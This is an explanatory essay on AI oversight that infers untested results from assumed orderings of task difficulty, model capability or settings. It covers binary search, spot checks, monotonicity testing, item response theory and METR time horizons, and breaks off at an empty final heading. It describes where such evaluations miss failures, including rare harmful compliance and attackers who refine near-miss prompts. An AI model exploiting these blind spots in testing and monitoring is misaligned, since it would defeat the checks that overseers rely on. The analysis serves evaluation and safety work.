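# When Oversight Relies on Assumed Orderings to Skip Checking Most Cases

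## What does it mean to infer unchecked behaviour from an ordering?

The developers, outside auditors and regulators who oversee an AI system can test only a few of the things it might do. They infer the rest, often from a ranking of cases. Suppose an evaluator ranks ten programming tasks by difficulty, from task one, which a beginner could finish in minutes, to task ten, which would take an expert a week. The model under test solves tasks one and two but fails task three. The evaluator stops there and reports that the model cannot do tasks three to ten.

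The evaluator tested the model on only three of those ten tasks. For the other seven, the evaluator relied on an *ordering assumption*, the premise that cases can be ranked so that the result on one determines the results on others that nobody checked. A *violation* is a pair of cases that breaks such an assumption, here a harder task that the model solves and an easier one that it fails. If the model would have solved task seven, the evaluator's report is wrong, even though the three recorded results would be the same.

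The evaluator hopes that capability works as it does in the high-jump analogy of *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026). An athlete with a capability of two metres clears any bar up to that height and reliably fails above it, so one number predicts the result at every height. Knowing that the athlete has cleared 85 percent of all attempts would be far less useful, because that figure doesn't show how high the bars were.

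### One assumption, stated from either end

We assume for now that the model either always succeeds at a given task or always fails. Tasks three and seven then have four possible combinations of outcomes, and the ordering assumption excludes one of them.

| | Solves task seven | Fails task seven |
|---|---|---|
| **Solves task three** | possible | possible |
| **Fails task three** | excluded | possible |

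"If the model fails task three, it fails task seven" and "If the model solves task seven, it solves task three" both exclude only the bottom-left cell, where the model fails task three but solves task seven. We use the first to reason upward from a failure and the second to reason downward from a success, but any fixed set of results makes them both true or both false. Logicians call the step from one to the other contraposition. It is valid for the "if" of textbook logic, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Conditionals* traces back to Philo of Megara. In this sense of "if", "if A then B" is false only when A is true and B is false.

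An evaluator can therefore start from either end of the list. If the model fails task three, the evaluator can infer that it would also fail tasks four to ten, and if it passes task seven, that it would also pass tasks one to six. The ordering doesn't support inferences in the other directions, so neither passing task two nor failing task seven shows whether the model can do task three.

### When results vary from run to run

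Developers usually run language models with some randomness in word choice, so the same model can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. Suppose the evaluator now runs one model on both tasks 100 times. The model solves task three in 96 runs and task seven in 50, and success on one task is independent of success on the other.

| Runs out of 100 | Solves task seven | Fails task seven | Total |
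|---|---|---|---|
| **Solves task three** | 48 | 48 | 96 |
| **Fails task three** | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| **Total** | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The model solved task seven in 50 runs, and in 48 of those it also solved task three. Inferring success on the easier task from success on the harder one is therefore right 96 percent of the time. This is the *consistency score*, the chance that a model solves the easier task of a pair given that it solved the harder one. But the evaluator who stopped at task three was inferring failure on the harder task from failure on the easier one. The model failed task three in four runs and solved task seven in two of them, so this inference is right half the time, no better than guessing about task seven without having looked at task three.

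A little algebra shows where the gap comes from. Let *v* be the share of runs with a violation, *h* the share in which the model solves the harder task, and *e* the share in which it fails the easier one. Then:

- consistency score = 1 − *v*/*h*
- chance that a failure on the easier task comes with a failure on the harder one = 1 − *v*/*e*

Both lines use the same violations but divide them by different totals. If there are no violations, both figures equal 1, as in the fixed case. Otherwise they agree only when *h* and *e* are equal. In the table, *v* is 0.02, *h* is 0.5 and *e* is 0.04. A weaker model can reverse the result. If it solves task three in 50 runs and task seven in 4, again with 2 violations, the upward inference is right 96 percent of the time and the consistency score is 50 percent. A high consistency score therefore doesn't justify stopping testing after a model fails an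 easy task.

A low overall rate of violations doesn't justify the inference either. In the table, 98 of the 100 runs contain no violation, but in 96 of those 98 the model solved task three, so the evaluator would have had no reason to stop. This is an instance of a general rule, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that the probability that a textbook "if A then B" is true is never lower than the probability of B given A, and can be much higher. In the 1960s, the philosopher Ernest Adams proposed measuring "if" by the conditional probability instead, and contraposition fails in the resulting logic. Van Rooij and Mirabile list contraposition first among four patterns of inference that are valid for the textbook "if" but invalid for the "if" of ordinary language.

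The evaluator can restore the equivalence by making the assumption about success rates instead of single runs. The rates in the table, 96 and 50 percent, are in the expected order even though single runs break it. If success rates never rise with difficulty, then a rate below 10 percent on task three implies a rate below 10 percent on task seven. Equivalently, a rate of at least 10 percent on task seven implies a rate of at least 10 percent on task three. But the evaluator must then know the rate on task three, and one failed attempt is a poor measure of it.

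### What an evaluator can rank

*Human difficulty* is how hard people rate a task, for instance by the time a professional would need. *Model difficulty* is how hard a task is for models, as shown by the failure rates of many of them. The evaluator's list ranks tasks by human difficulty, from those that take a beginner minutes to those that take an expert a week, and a model's failures need not follow that ranking. According to *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, AI systems tend to have "jagged" profiles of capability, so people's intuitions about where they will struggle are unreliable.

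Evaluators also rank models by capability. A developer that has run its largest model on all ten tasks may skip most of them for a smaller version, assuming that the smaller model will fail any task the larger one failed. The larger model then serves as a *reference model*, whose results the developer uses to clear a model it has tested less.

A single model's settings can also be ranked. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines *inference-time scaling* as improving a system's capabilities by giving it more computing resources while it works on an answer. If the model fails task three with an hour of computing, the evaluator presumes it would also fail with a minute.

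Sometimes the ordered items are answers. Logic may require one probability to be at least as large as another. Preferences give a looser ranking. A judge who prefers answer A to B, and B to C, presumably prefers A to C, so an overseer who collects human ratings may never ask the judge to compare A and C.

Evaluators can combine these rankings. If a large model fails task three, they might conclude that a small model would fail task seven. This assumes that the small model fails whatever the large one fails, and that a model that fails task three also fails task seven. If either assumption is false, the conclusion is unsupported.

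Some rankings are also incomplete. A *total order* ranks every pair of items, as with numbers on a line, while a *partial order* can leave some pairs unranked. In both, if task seven is harder than task five and task five is harder than task three, then task seven is harder than task three. Suppose the evaluator calls one task harder than another only when it is longer and also demands more specialist knowledge. A long routine task and a short cryptography task are then incomparable, so a failure on the routine task supports no conclusion about the cryptography task. The evaluator can still list all ten tasks in one column, but part of that order will be the evaluator's choice and will not reflect difficulty. Similarly, if one model is stronger at programming and another at chemistry, neither can stand in for the other in both fields.

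### Orderings in the truth and orderings in behaviour

An *ordering in the truth* is a relation that the correct answers must obey by logic, whatever any model does. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives an example from football. A forecaster who gave Argentina a 50 percent chance of winning the 2026 World Cup had to give it at least a 50 percent chance of surviving the group stage, because a team must survive the group stage to win the tournament.

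An *ordering in behaviour* is a relation that people expect a model's successes and failures to follow, and only evidence can support it. The inference "It failed task three, so it will fail task seven" relies on such an ordering. It is logically possible for a model to fail task three and still solve task seven. Its training data may have included a near copy of task seven, or task three may require a skill that task seven does not.

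The difference matters most when the ordering appears to be violated. If the forecaster had given Argentina a 50 percent chance of winning the trophy and a 40 percent chance of getting through the group stage, at least one of the numbers would have been wrong, though nobody could have said which, and the ordering would still have held. When a model fails task three and solves task seven, both results are real and the evaluator's assumed ordering is wrong, so every other result inferred from it is in doubt.

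Preferences don't fit neatly into either category. A rational judge who prefers A to B and B to C arguably ought to prefer A to C, but whether a given person or model will do so is an empirical question.

A *consistency check* uses an ordering or other logical relation in the truth to find errors without knowing the right answers. Fluri and colleagues define it as a search for inputs that stand in some relation P, where the true answers must then stand in some relation Q but the model's answers do not. Q may be equality. For example, a chess position should keep the same evaluation when White and Black swap positions on the board, along with the turn to move. Q may also be an ordering, such as the rule that forecasts of the 100-metre world record should never get slower from one year to the next. One counterexample proves that the model is wrong somewhere, but passing the check proves much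 less. A forecaster who gave Argentina a 5 percent chance of winning the trophy and a 10 percent chance of getting through the group stage would pass, yet both numbers might be badly off. A model that gives different answers to the same question can also break a relation by chance, and averaging over several answers reduces this problem.

### Why overseers need shortcuts

By mid-2025, people were sending ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day, according to the United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. At one minute per message, reading one day's messages would take more than five million people a full eight-hour shift, not counting the replies. Testing before release cannot make up for this, because in what Bengio and colleagues call open-ended domains, developers typically cannot anticipate every way someone might use a system, let alone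 test it.

AI companies face the same shortage too. Fortune (2026) reported in June that engineers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ship roughly eight times as much code per quarter as they did before 2025, and that Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code the company adopts. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes human review as a bottleneck, with many proposed changes skimmed rather than read closely. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before the output becomes too hard for experts to understand.

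Research on *scalable oversight* addresses both volume and difficulty. An early definition from 2016, cited by Bodkin and colleagues, concerns the effective use of limited human oversight in training AI models. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. Both problems make it tempting to rely on an ordering, but the risks differ. An overseer who is short of time skips checks that someone could still do later, while one who cannot judge task ten at all uses the ordering in place of a check that nobody can do, so a violation there may never be discovered.

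A *capability evaluation* is a systematic test of what a model can do and how well. Success in such a test is direct evidence of ability. Failure shows only that the model failed that task on that attempt, with the tools and instructions it had. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that current tests are not sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability, and that the worst behaviour an assessment finds is typically only a lower bound on the harm a model could do. To conclude from a failure that a model cannot do something, the evaluator needs a further premise, which an ordering assumption can supply. When the task of interest is dangerous, such as helping to release a pathogen, evaluators cannot safely let the model try it and may have little besides such an assumption to rely on. They instead use a *proxy task*, a safe task that they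 can test, and take failure on it to show that the model cannot do the dangerous one.

Results of this kind can become part of a *safety case*, a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British nuclear engineering formally adopted the format in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. Its sketch for an advanced AI system rests on an *inability argument*, an argument that the system is too weak to cause a given harm even if it tried. If the ten tasks were part of such a case, the three test results would be the evidence, the model's inability to do tasks four to ten would be a step in the argument, and only the ordering assumption would connect the two. The paper also requires a safety case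 to state its assumptions clearly, so the evaluator would have to write down the ordering and defend it.

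## How many checks does an ordering save, and what does a violation do to the guarantee?

Suppose the evaluator's list grows from ten tasks to 1,000, still ranked from easiest to hardest, and the model either always solves a given task or always fails it. If the ordering holds, the model solves every task up to some point and fails every task after it. That boundary can fall in 1,001 places, because the model may solve no tasks, all 1,000 or any number in between.

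The quickest way to find the boundary is *binary search*, which means checking the middle of whatever range remains. If the model fails task 500, the boundary lies below that task, so the evaluator tries task 250 next. A pass/fail check can at best halve the number of possible positions, so *n* ranked tasks need up to log₂(*n* + 1) checks, rounded up. Ten tasks need at most 4 checks, 1,000 need 10 and a million need 20.

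A model that can do none of the tasks on the list takes even less work to evaluate. If it fails the easiest task, the evaluator can conclude from that one check that it fails all 1,000. This is the largest saving an ordering can give, but the other 999 conclusions then depend on one result.

The evaluator must also be able to choose each task after seeing the previous result. Choosing all the tasks in advance saves nothing if the aim is to find the exact boundary. A model that solves the first 499 tasks and one that solves the first 500 differ only on task 500, so they get the same results on any test that omits it.

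### What one misplaced task can do

Binary search only checks tasks whose results the earlier checks do not determine, so whatever the model does on each one, some position of the boundary will fit all the results. The search therefore cannot reveal a violation. An evaluator could run all ten checks on a model with hundreds of violations and see nothing unusual.

The harm from a misplaced task depends on where it lies. Suppose the model solves tasks 1 to 400 and also task 700. It fails task 500, so the evaluator never checks harder tasks, and the report is wrong only about task 700. Now suppose instead that the model solves tasks 1 to 700 except for task 500, which uses a file format it cannot read. The model fails the first check, on task 500, then passes every later check, all on easier tasks. The evaluator reports that it can do tasks 1 to 499 and nothing harder, which wrongly rules out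 the 200 tasks from 501 to 700.

If the ordering holds, ten checks establish all 1,000 results with certainty. Otherwise, they establish only the ten results checked, and the evaluator can't tell from those ten whether the ordering holds.

### When some cases have no ranking between them

An ordering saves far fewer checks when it is only partial. Suppose the evaluator describes each task by ten yes/no features that make it harder, such as needing specialist knowledge or an unfamiliar tool. These features give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations. One combination is harder than another if it has all the other's features and at least one more. The ordering assumption is that adding a feature never turns a failure into a success. Mathematicians call a yes/no function with this kind of property a *monotone Boolean function*.

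If the 1,024 combinations formed a single ranking, 11 checks would find the boundary, but in this partial order the evaluator may need 462. Suppose the model solves every task with up to five of the features and fails every task with six or more. There are 252 combinations with exactly five features, and none is harder than another. If the model failed just one of them, the ordering would still hold and no other result would change, so the evaluator has to check each one. The same is true of the 210 combinations with exactly six features. *Competitive learning of monotone Boolean functions* (2014) states the general rule that the results along both sides of the boundary are enough to determine the whole function, and that all of them are needed.

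For *n* features, the number of checks needed in the worst case is the number of combinations with exactly *n*/2 features (rounded down), plus the number with one feature more. Korobkov proved in 1965 that no method can guarantee fewer, and a year later Hansel found a method that never needs more. Ersek Uyanık (2023) explains Hansel's theorem in *Elicitation of the parameters of a multi-criteria sorting model*, while working out how to question a decision-maker efficiently.

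| Yes/no features | Combinations | Checks in the worst case | Checks if they formed one ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 32 | 20 | 6 |
| 7 | 128 | 70 | 8 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 462 | 11 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 352,716 | 21 |

Hansel's method divides the combinations into chains, in which each task adds one feature to the one before, and works from the shortest chain to the longest. With three features A, B and C, the short chains are "B, then B and C" and "C, then A and C". The long chain runs from no features to A, then A and B, then all three. The evaluator first checks the four tasks in the short chains. If the model solves B, it must also solve the task with no features, and if it fails B, it must also fail the task with both A and B. The result for A and C similarly settles either A alone or all three features. At most two tasks in the long chain remain open, so the evaluator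 checks at most six of the eight tasks. With ten features there are 42 chains of a single task, which need one check each, and 210 longer chains, which need at most two each. The total is again 462.

The typical case is not much better than the worst. Ersek Uyanık ran a different questioning procedure on all 7,828,354 possible boundaries for six features, and it needed about 28 checks on average for the 64 combinations.

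Skipping more checks requires stronger assumptions. Ranking the features by importance makes more pairs of tasks comparable, and with five features Ersek Uyanık found that this cuts the number of possible boundaries from 7,581 to 118. The evaluator might also assume that the model fails for only a few reasons. Gerbner, Imolay and colleagues (2024) show in *Identification of a monotone Boolean function with k "reasons" as a combinatorial search problem* that if a single combination of features causes every failure, ten checks are enough for ten features. The evaluator starts with the task that has all ten and removes each feature in turn. If the model succeeds without a feature, that feature belongs to the combination. But the model's behaviour may violate any of these extra assumptions.

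### When a check can give the wrong result

So far we have assumed that every check is right, but a grader may misjudge an answer, or a model that usually solves a task may fail it once. If each check is right 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all ten checks of a binary search are right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. A single error misplaces the boundary, because the evaluator discards the part of the list that contains the boundary and never returns to it. An early error can misplace the boundary by hundreds of tasks.

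The simplest remedy is to repeat each check and take the majority result.

| Runs per task | Total checks | Chance that all ten majority results are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 35% |
| 3 | 30 | 75% |
| 5 | 50 | 92% |
| 7 | 70 | 97% |

*The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (2009) gives a general formula for a sufficient number of repeats: ln(*s*/*δ*)/(½ − *α*)², where *s* is the number of steps, *δ* the acceptable chance of a mistake anywhere and *α* the error rate of one check. The formula can give more repeats than necessary. For ten steps, a 5 percent chance of a mistake and our error rate, it gives 34, but seven are enough. Longer searches need only slightly more repeats per step, while less reliable checks need many more. By the formula, a check that is right 60 percent of the time needs 16 times as many repeats as one that is right 90 percent of the time.

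Better methods never discard any part of the list completely, so later results can outweigh an early error. The evaluator starts with equal weight on every possible boundary, checks a task near the middle of the total weight, and shifts weight towards the positions that fit the result. Gretta and Price (2023), in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, cite a 1974 bound for this problem by Burnashev and Zigangirov. For 1,000 tasks, 90 percent accuracy and 95 percent confidence, the bound is about 33 checks on average.

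Assuming a fixed error rate is often too optimistic, though, because a model's success rate may fall gradually as tasks get harder. If the model solves task 500 in 51 percent of runs and task 501 in 49 percent, the evaluator would need thousands of runs to show that the 50 percent mark lies between them. Gretta and Price compare this to finding the dose of a substance that kills half a population, where tests near that dose are the least informative. They therefore look only for a place in the ranking where the success rate passes within a chosen margin of the target. For a target of 50 percent and a margin of ten percentage points, the main term of their bound is about 345 checks for 1,000 tasks. Halving the margin quadruples this to about 1,380, which is more than running every task once.

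All these calculations assume that errors are independent. If the evaluator has given the model a broken tool, all seven runs will probably fail. Repeats also don't help with the unreadable file format at task 500. They only make the evaluator more confident in a result that is correct for that task but misleading about the next 200.

### What spot checks can establish

To find violations, the evaluator has to check cases that the ordering would otherwise let them skip. A *spot check* tests one of these cases, chosen at random. It reveals a violation if the model solves a task that the evaluator had inferred it would fail.

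Suppose the inferred result is wrong for a share *p* of the skipped cases. The chance that *k* spot checks find none of these violations is (1 − *p*)^*k*. If *p* is 1 percent, the evaluator needs 299 checks for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

| Share of skipped cases that are violations | Spot checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
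| 1 in 1 million | about 3 million |

The same arithmetic lets an evaluator who finds no violations in *k* spot checks say with 95 percent confidence that the violation rate is below about 3/*k*. Drug regulators use this "rule of three" for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that not seeing a side effect does not mean the drug has none.

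When the skipped cases number in the millions, 299 checks use up very little of the saving, but they use up much more of it when the list is short. In our example, the evaluator ran ten tasks and skipped 990. If ten of the 990 are violations, the evaluator needs about 256 spot checks for a 95 percent chance of finding one, which uses up about a quarter of the saving. If there is only one violation, the evaluator needs 941, which uses up almost all of it.

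Rare violations are a serious problem for systems with many users. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a chat model that wrongly complies with one prompt in a hundred million. A test of a million prompts would probably include none of these, but ten billion prompts from users would include about a hundred.

Developers can learn more from each test by measuring how close the model came to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated each test prompt's probability of producing a harmful output, even for prompts that had not yet produced one. They fitted a line to the ten highest probabilities, suitably rescaled, and extended it to larger numbers of prompts. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the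 true risk. This gives useful evidence about moderately rare failures, but it replaces one assumption with another, that the line continues. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that it may not continue if users send a rare kind of prompt that the test lacks. When they tested the method with eleven models on real prompts marked as toxic, it underestimated every model's highest probability of beginning a response with an offensive word.

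A spot check estimates how common violations are among cases drawn at random, which can understate the risk from people who look for violations on purpose. An attacker can start from a prompt that nearly worked, vary it until it works, and pass it on to others. A violation that makes up a millionth of the skipped cases may then account for a large share of the attempts that matter. Jones and colleagues limited their misuse forecasts to adversaries who do not adapt to the model's responses. Even an accurate estimate of the random rate is little help in predicting how long an adaptive adversary will take to find a violation.

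### Testing the ordering itself

Since the 1990s, computer scientists have studied a closely related question, which is how many results someone must look at to tell whether a whole set is in order. An exact answer requires reading the entire list, as Sofya Raskhodnikova explains in a lecture on lists of numbers, because a single misplaced entry could be anywhere. Researchers therefore work on an easier problem. They look for a test that accepts sorted lists and probably rejects lists that are *ε-far* from sorted, meaning that at least a share *ε* of the entries would have to change to put the list in order.

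*Spot-Checkers* (Ergün, Kannan and colleagues, 1999) compares spot-checking to highway patrols that stop drivers at random points. Whether a spot-check finds disorder depends on which entries it compares. Comparing a few neighbours will probably miss the disorder in a list that runs from 501 to 1,000 and then from 1 to 500, because only one neighbouring pair is out of order, even though half the entries would have to move to sort the list. Comparing a few random pairs will probably miss it in a long list that runs 2, 1, 4, 3, 6, 5 and so on, because almost every such pair is in order.

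Their solution is to pick a random entry and look for it by binary search, as if its position were unknown. If the search ends up somewhere else, the list is not sorted. Any two entries that pass must be in the right order relative to each other, because at some step the search for the smaller one went left and the search for the larger one went right. So if at least 1 percent of the entries would have to change to make the list sorted, at least 1 percent of them fail this test, and testing 299 random entries gives a 95 percent chance of finding one that fails. In a list of a billion entries, each search takes about 30 comparisons, so the whole test takes roughly 9,000. An evaluator could use the same test on a long list of success rates ranked by difficulty, if the rates were known precisely.

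*Testing Monotonicity* (Goldreich, Goldwasser and colleagues, 1999) proposes an even simpler test for partial orders built from yes/no features. The evaluator picks a random task, adds or removes one random feature, and runs the model on both versions. If the model fails the easier version and solves the harder one, the pair violates the ordering. The paper proves that if a share *ε* of all results must change to restore order, then at least *ε*/*n* of these pairs are violations, where *n* is the number of features. With 50 features and an *ε* of 1 percent, at least one pair in 5,000 is a violation, and about 15,000 random pairs give a 95 percent chance of finding one. That is a tiny fraction of the roughly 10¹⁵ possible combinations. With ten features, however, the same calculation gives about 3,000 pairs, so running all 1,024 tasks would take less work.

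Matching the pairs is essential because two tasks drawn separately at random are rarely comparable. Goldreich and colleagues show that a test limited to such draws can need exponentially more tasks as the number of features grows.

A later method, from 2018, needs fewer checks, roughly proportional to the square root of *n* for a fixed *ε*. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Boolean function monotonicity testing requires (almost) n^(1/2) queries* that no method can do substantially better, even if it chooses each check based on earlier results. Testing whether a large set of results is roughly ordered therefore takes far fewer checks than finding its boundary, where the number of checks in the worst case grows almost as fast as the number of combinations.

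The test needs fewer checks because its conclusion is weaker. A model that passes is probably close to ordered, but it may still have exceptions. With 50 features, 1 percent of the combinations is about 11 trillion tasks. If the model breaks the ordering on a single task, at most 50 matched pairs reveal it, and a random pair has at most about a one in 560 trillion chance of being one of them. Ergün and colleagues likewise note that their tests detect a single wrong bit only with a small probability.

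Whether an ordering that holds in nearly all cases is good enough depends on how much harm an exception can do. Suppose an overseer skips a million cases and has good evidence that at most one in 10,000 breaks the ordering, so there may be up to 100 exceptions. If the cases are routine code changes and each bad one takes an engineer an hour to fix, the exceptions take at most 100 hours, far less than the time saved by skipping the reviews. If a single exception could help someone release a pathogen, the 999,900 correct inferences do nothing to limit the harm. The overseer then has to test the most dangerous cases directly, test the closest safe substitutes, or find a reason to believe that the ordering holds for those cases in particular.

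## How do capability scores build in an ordering of difficulty?

Developers often report a model's results on a test as a single score. A score of three out of ten doesn't normally show which tasks the model solved, because there are 120 ways to pick three tasks out of ten. If the tasks form a perfect ranking of difficulty, however, only one of the 120 is possible, because a model that scores three must have solved the three easiest tasks and failed the other seven.

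A test with this property is called a *Guttman scale*. The standard example is a set of questions about contact with immigrants. Anyone who would welcome an immigrant into the family would presumably also accept one as a neighbour, so the number of "yes" answers shows which questions they agreed to. Ten pass/fail tasks can produce 1,024 patterns of results, but a Guttman scale allows only 11 of them. The claim that a set of tasks forms such a scale is a hypothesis about the models that take the test, and a single violation disproves it. Large sets of real results nearly always contain some violations, so test designers usually assume only that a test-taker is more likely to solve the easier tasks.

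### Ability and difficulty on one scale

*Item response theory* is a family of statistical methods from educational testing. It estimates the abilities of test-takers and the difficulties of questions from the same table of results. Its simplest version, the *Rasch model*, gives the chance *P* that a test-taker of ability *θ* solves a task of difficulty *b*:

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*θ* − *b*)))

A language model's chance of solving a task depends only on the gap between its ability and the task's difficulty. If the two are equal, the model solves the task half the time. If its ability is one unit higher, it solves the task 73 percent of the time, and if two units higher, 88 percent. The statistician looks for the abilities and difficulties that best explain the recorded results, so *b* measures how hard a task is for language models, regardless of how hard people think it is.

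In the Rasch model, every task's curve has the same shape, so the curves never cross. If task seven has a higher difficulty *b* than task three, then every model, weak or strong, is more likely to solve task three. Because the formula builds in this shared ordering, fitting it to any table of results produces a single ranking, even if half the models did better on task seven. Two models with the same number of successes on a test also get the same ability estimate, even if one solved the three easiest tasks and the other the three hardest.

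Individual runs can still violate the ordering, and the formula determines how often. If a model's results on two tasks are independent and it solves exactly one of them, the odds that it solved the harder one are e^(−*d*) to 1, where *d* is the difference in difficulty, whatever the model's ability. In the first section, one model's success rates on tasks three and seven were 96 and 50 percent, and the other's were 50 and 4 percent. Both pairs imply a gap of about 3.2, which gives 2 violations for every 48 runs in which the model solves only the easier task. As the gaps between tasks grow, violations become rarer and the Rasch model approaches a Guttman scale.

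### When the ranking depends on ability

The *two-parameter model* adds a number *a* for each task, its *discrimination*, which measures how sharply success rises with ability:

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

The curves can now cross. Suppose task A is long and routine, with many chances for error, and has *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0. Task B depends on a single insight that capable models nearly always reach, and has *a* = 2 and *b* = 1.

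| Ability | Solves task A | Solves task B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 12% |
| 1 | 62% | 50% |
| 2 | 73% | 88% |
| 3 | 82% | 98% |

Task B has the higher *b*, and weak models are more likely to fail it than task A. Above an ability of about 1.3, models are more likely to fail task A, so no single ranking of the two tasks is right for every model. If an evaluator sees a model of ability 3 fail task A and infers that it would also fail task B, the inference is wrong 98 percent of the time.

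A three-parameter version adds a guessing rate, which sets a floor under each curve. On a question with four options, even a very weak model may be right a quarter of the time, so one success is poor evidence that it could answer easier questions.

### Adaptive testing

If an evaluator already knows the difficulties, a new model doesn't need to take the whole test. *Adaptive testing* chooses each question according to the answers so far. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies the method to safety tests. The procedure runs roughly as follows:

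1. The evaluator fits *a* and *b* for every question, using results from models that have taken the full test.
2. The new model gets a provisional ability estimate.
3. The evaluator picks the unused question that is most informative at that ability, records the model's answer and updates the estimate.
4. The evaluator repeats step 3 until the estimate is precise enough or the budget runs out.

A question's information is *a*²*P*(1 − *P*). With *a* = 1, a question the model has an even chance of getting right provides 0.25, about 25 times as much as one it would get right 99 percent of the time. The standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information, so 100 questions at even odds give a standard error of about 0.2. The evaluator therefore concentrates on the region where the model starts to fail, as in the noisy binary search of the previous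 section.

The formula converts the resulting ability estimate into a chance of success on every question, including those the evaluator never asked. A strong model gets very few easy questions, so the test will probably miss any odd weakness among them. The difficulties also come from older models, and different questions may be hard for a new model.

In 2024, the tinyBenchmarks project estimated models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of about 14,000 questions, from 100 questions chosen in advance, with an average error of about two percentage points. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) chose questions adaptively and ranked models more accurately than every method it was compared with, though its advantage over random questions scored with the same formulas shrank as the test got longer. It also gave better evaluations than plain accuracy on the full test, so a shorter test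 isn't always worse. But a small error in the overall score doesn't rule out a large error on any single skipped question.

### Does the ranking survive translation?

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, tested whether a ranking of questions still holds when the questions appear in another language. They ran about 100 models on maths problems in 11 languages and on general-knowledge questions in seven, and fitted the formulas separately for each language. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models have.

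The difficulty rankings carried over only partly between languages. For the maths problems, the average correlation between two languages' rankings was 0.50, where 1 means identical rankings. German and Russian reached 0.72, but French and Telugu only 0.19. The correlation for discrimination (*a*) averaged about 0.10. This is a problem for adaptive testing, because the information formula squares *a* and so gives it great weight.

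After correcting for some languages being harder for models overall, Dhar and colleagues found that 48 percent of the maths problems and 32 percent of the general-knowledge questions they tested were significantly easier or harder than in English. For a model whose ability matched the difficulty of one of these questions, the chance of a correct answer shifted by about 38 percentage points on average.

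Model rankings were much more stable. Dhar and colleagues used Rasch difficulties from one language to select half the questions, then compared the resulting ranking of models with the full-test ranking in another language. For models left out of the fitting, the median correlation between the two rankings was 0.95 in maths and 0.88 in general knowledge. Selecting questions by average accuracy, without item response theory, worked equally well.

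A score can therefore rank models nearly correctly even when the difficulty order of many questions has changed, which is good enough for a leaderboard. But an evaluator who skips questions needs that difficulty order to hold, and an order fitted in English gives little support for inferences about a model's answers in Telugu.

### METR's time horizon

The units of ability in item response theory have no everyday meaning. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures capability in hours instead. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's *50% time horizon* as the time people typically take to complete tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. This is not the time the model itself takes, which is usually much shorter.

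The version of the test that METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29 percent of the tasks it had no valid times and used experts' estimates. Each AI model then attempts each task several times, a program marks the attempts, and METR fits a curve to the results:

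*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's 50% horizon and *β* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The formula is related to the Rasch model but uses the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. Its ordering assumption is that tasks which take people longer are also harder for every model.

METR fits a separate *β* for each model, so two models' curves can cross, with one better on short tasks and the other on long ones. Alexander Barry's analysis for METR (2026) found that a single *β* for all models predicted unseen results better. With a single *β*, the model with the longer horizon is predicted to do better on tasks of every length.

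In March 2026, Barry estimated the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours and 59 minutes. Cotra (2026) reports a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The test tasks soon became too easy to measure newer models reliably. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks.

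METR published new results in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but that models were weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

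Thomas Kwa, a main author of the original paper, set out the method's limits in a January post for METR (2026). Horizons differ greatly between fields and are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. Kwa also warned that a 50% horizon doesn't mean people can hand over all shorter tasks, since some are only worth automating at a success rate of 98% or more. Measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of task lengths, close to the 299 spot checks needed to find a violation that occurs in one case in a hundred.

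### What the curve fills in

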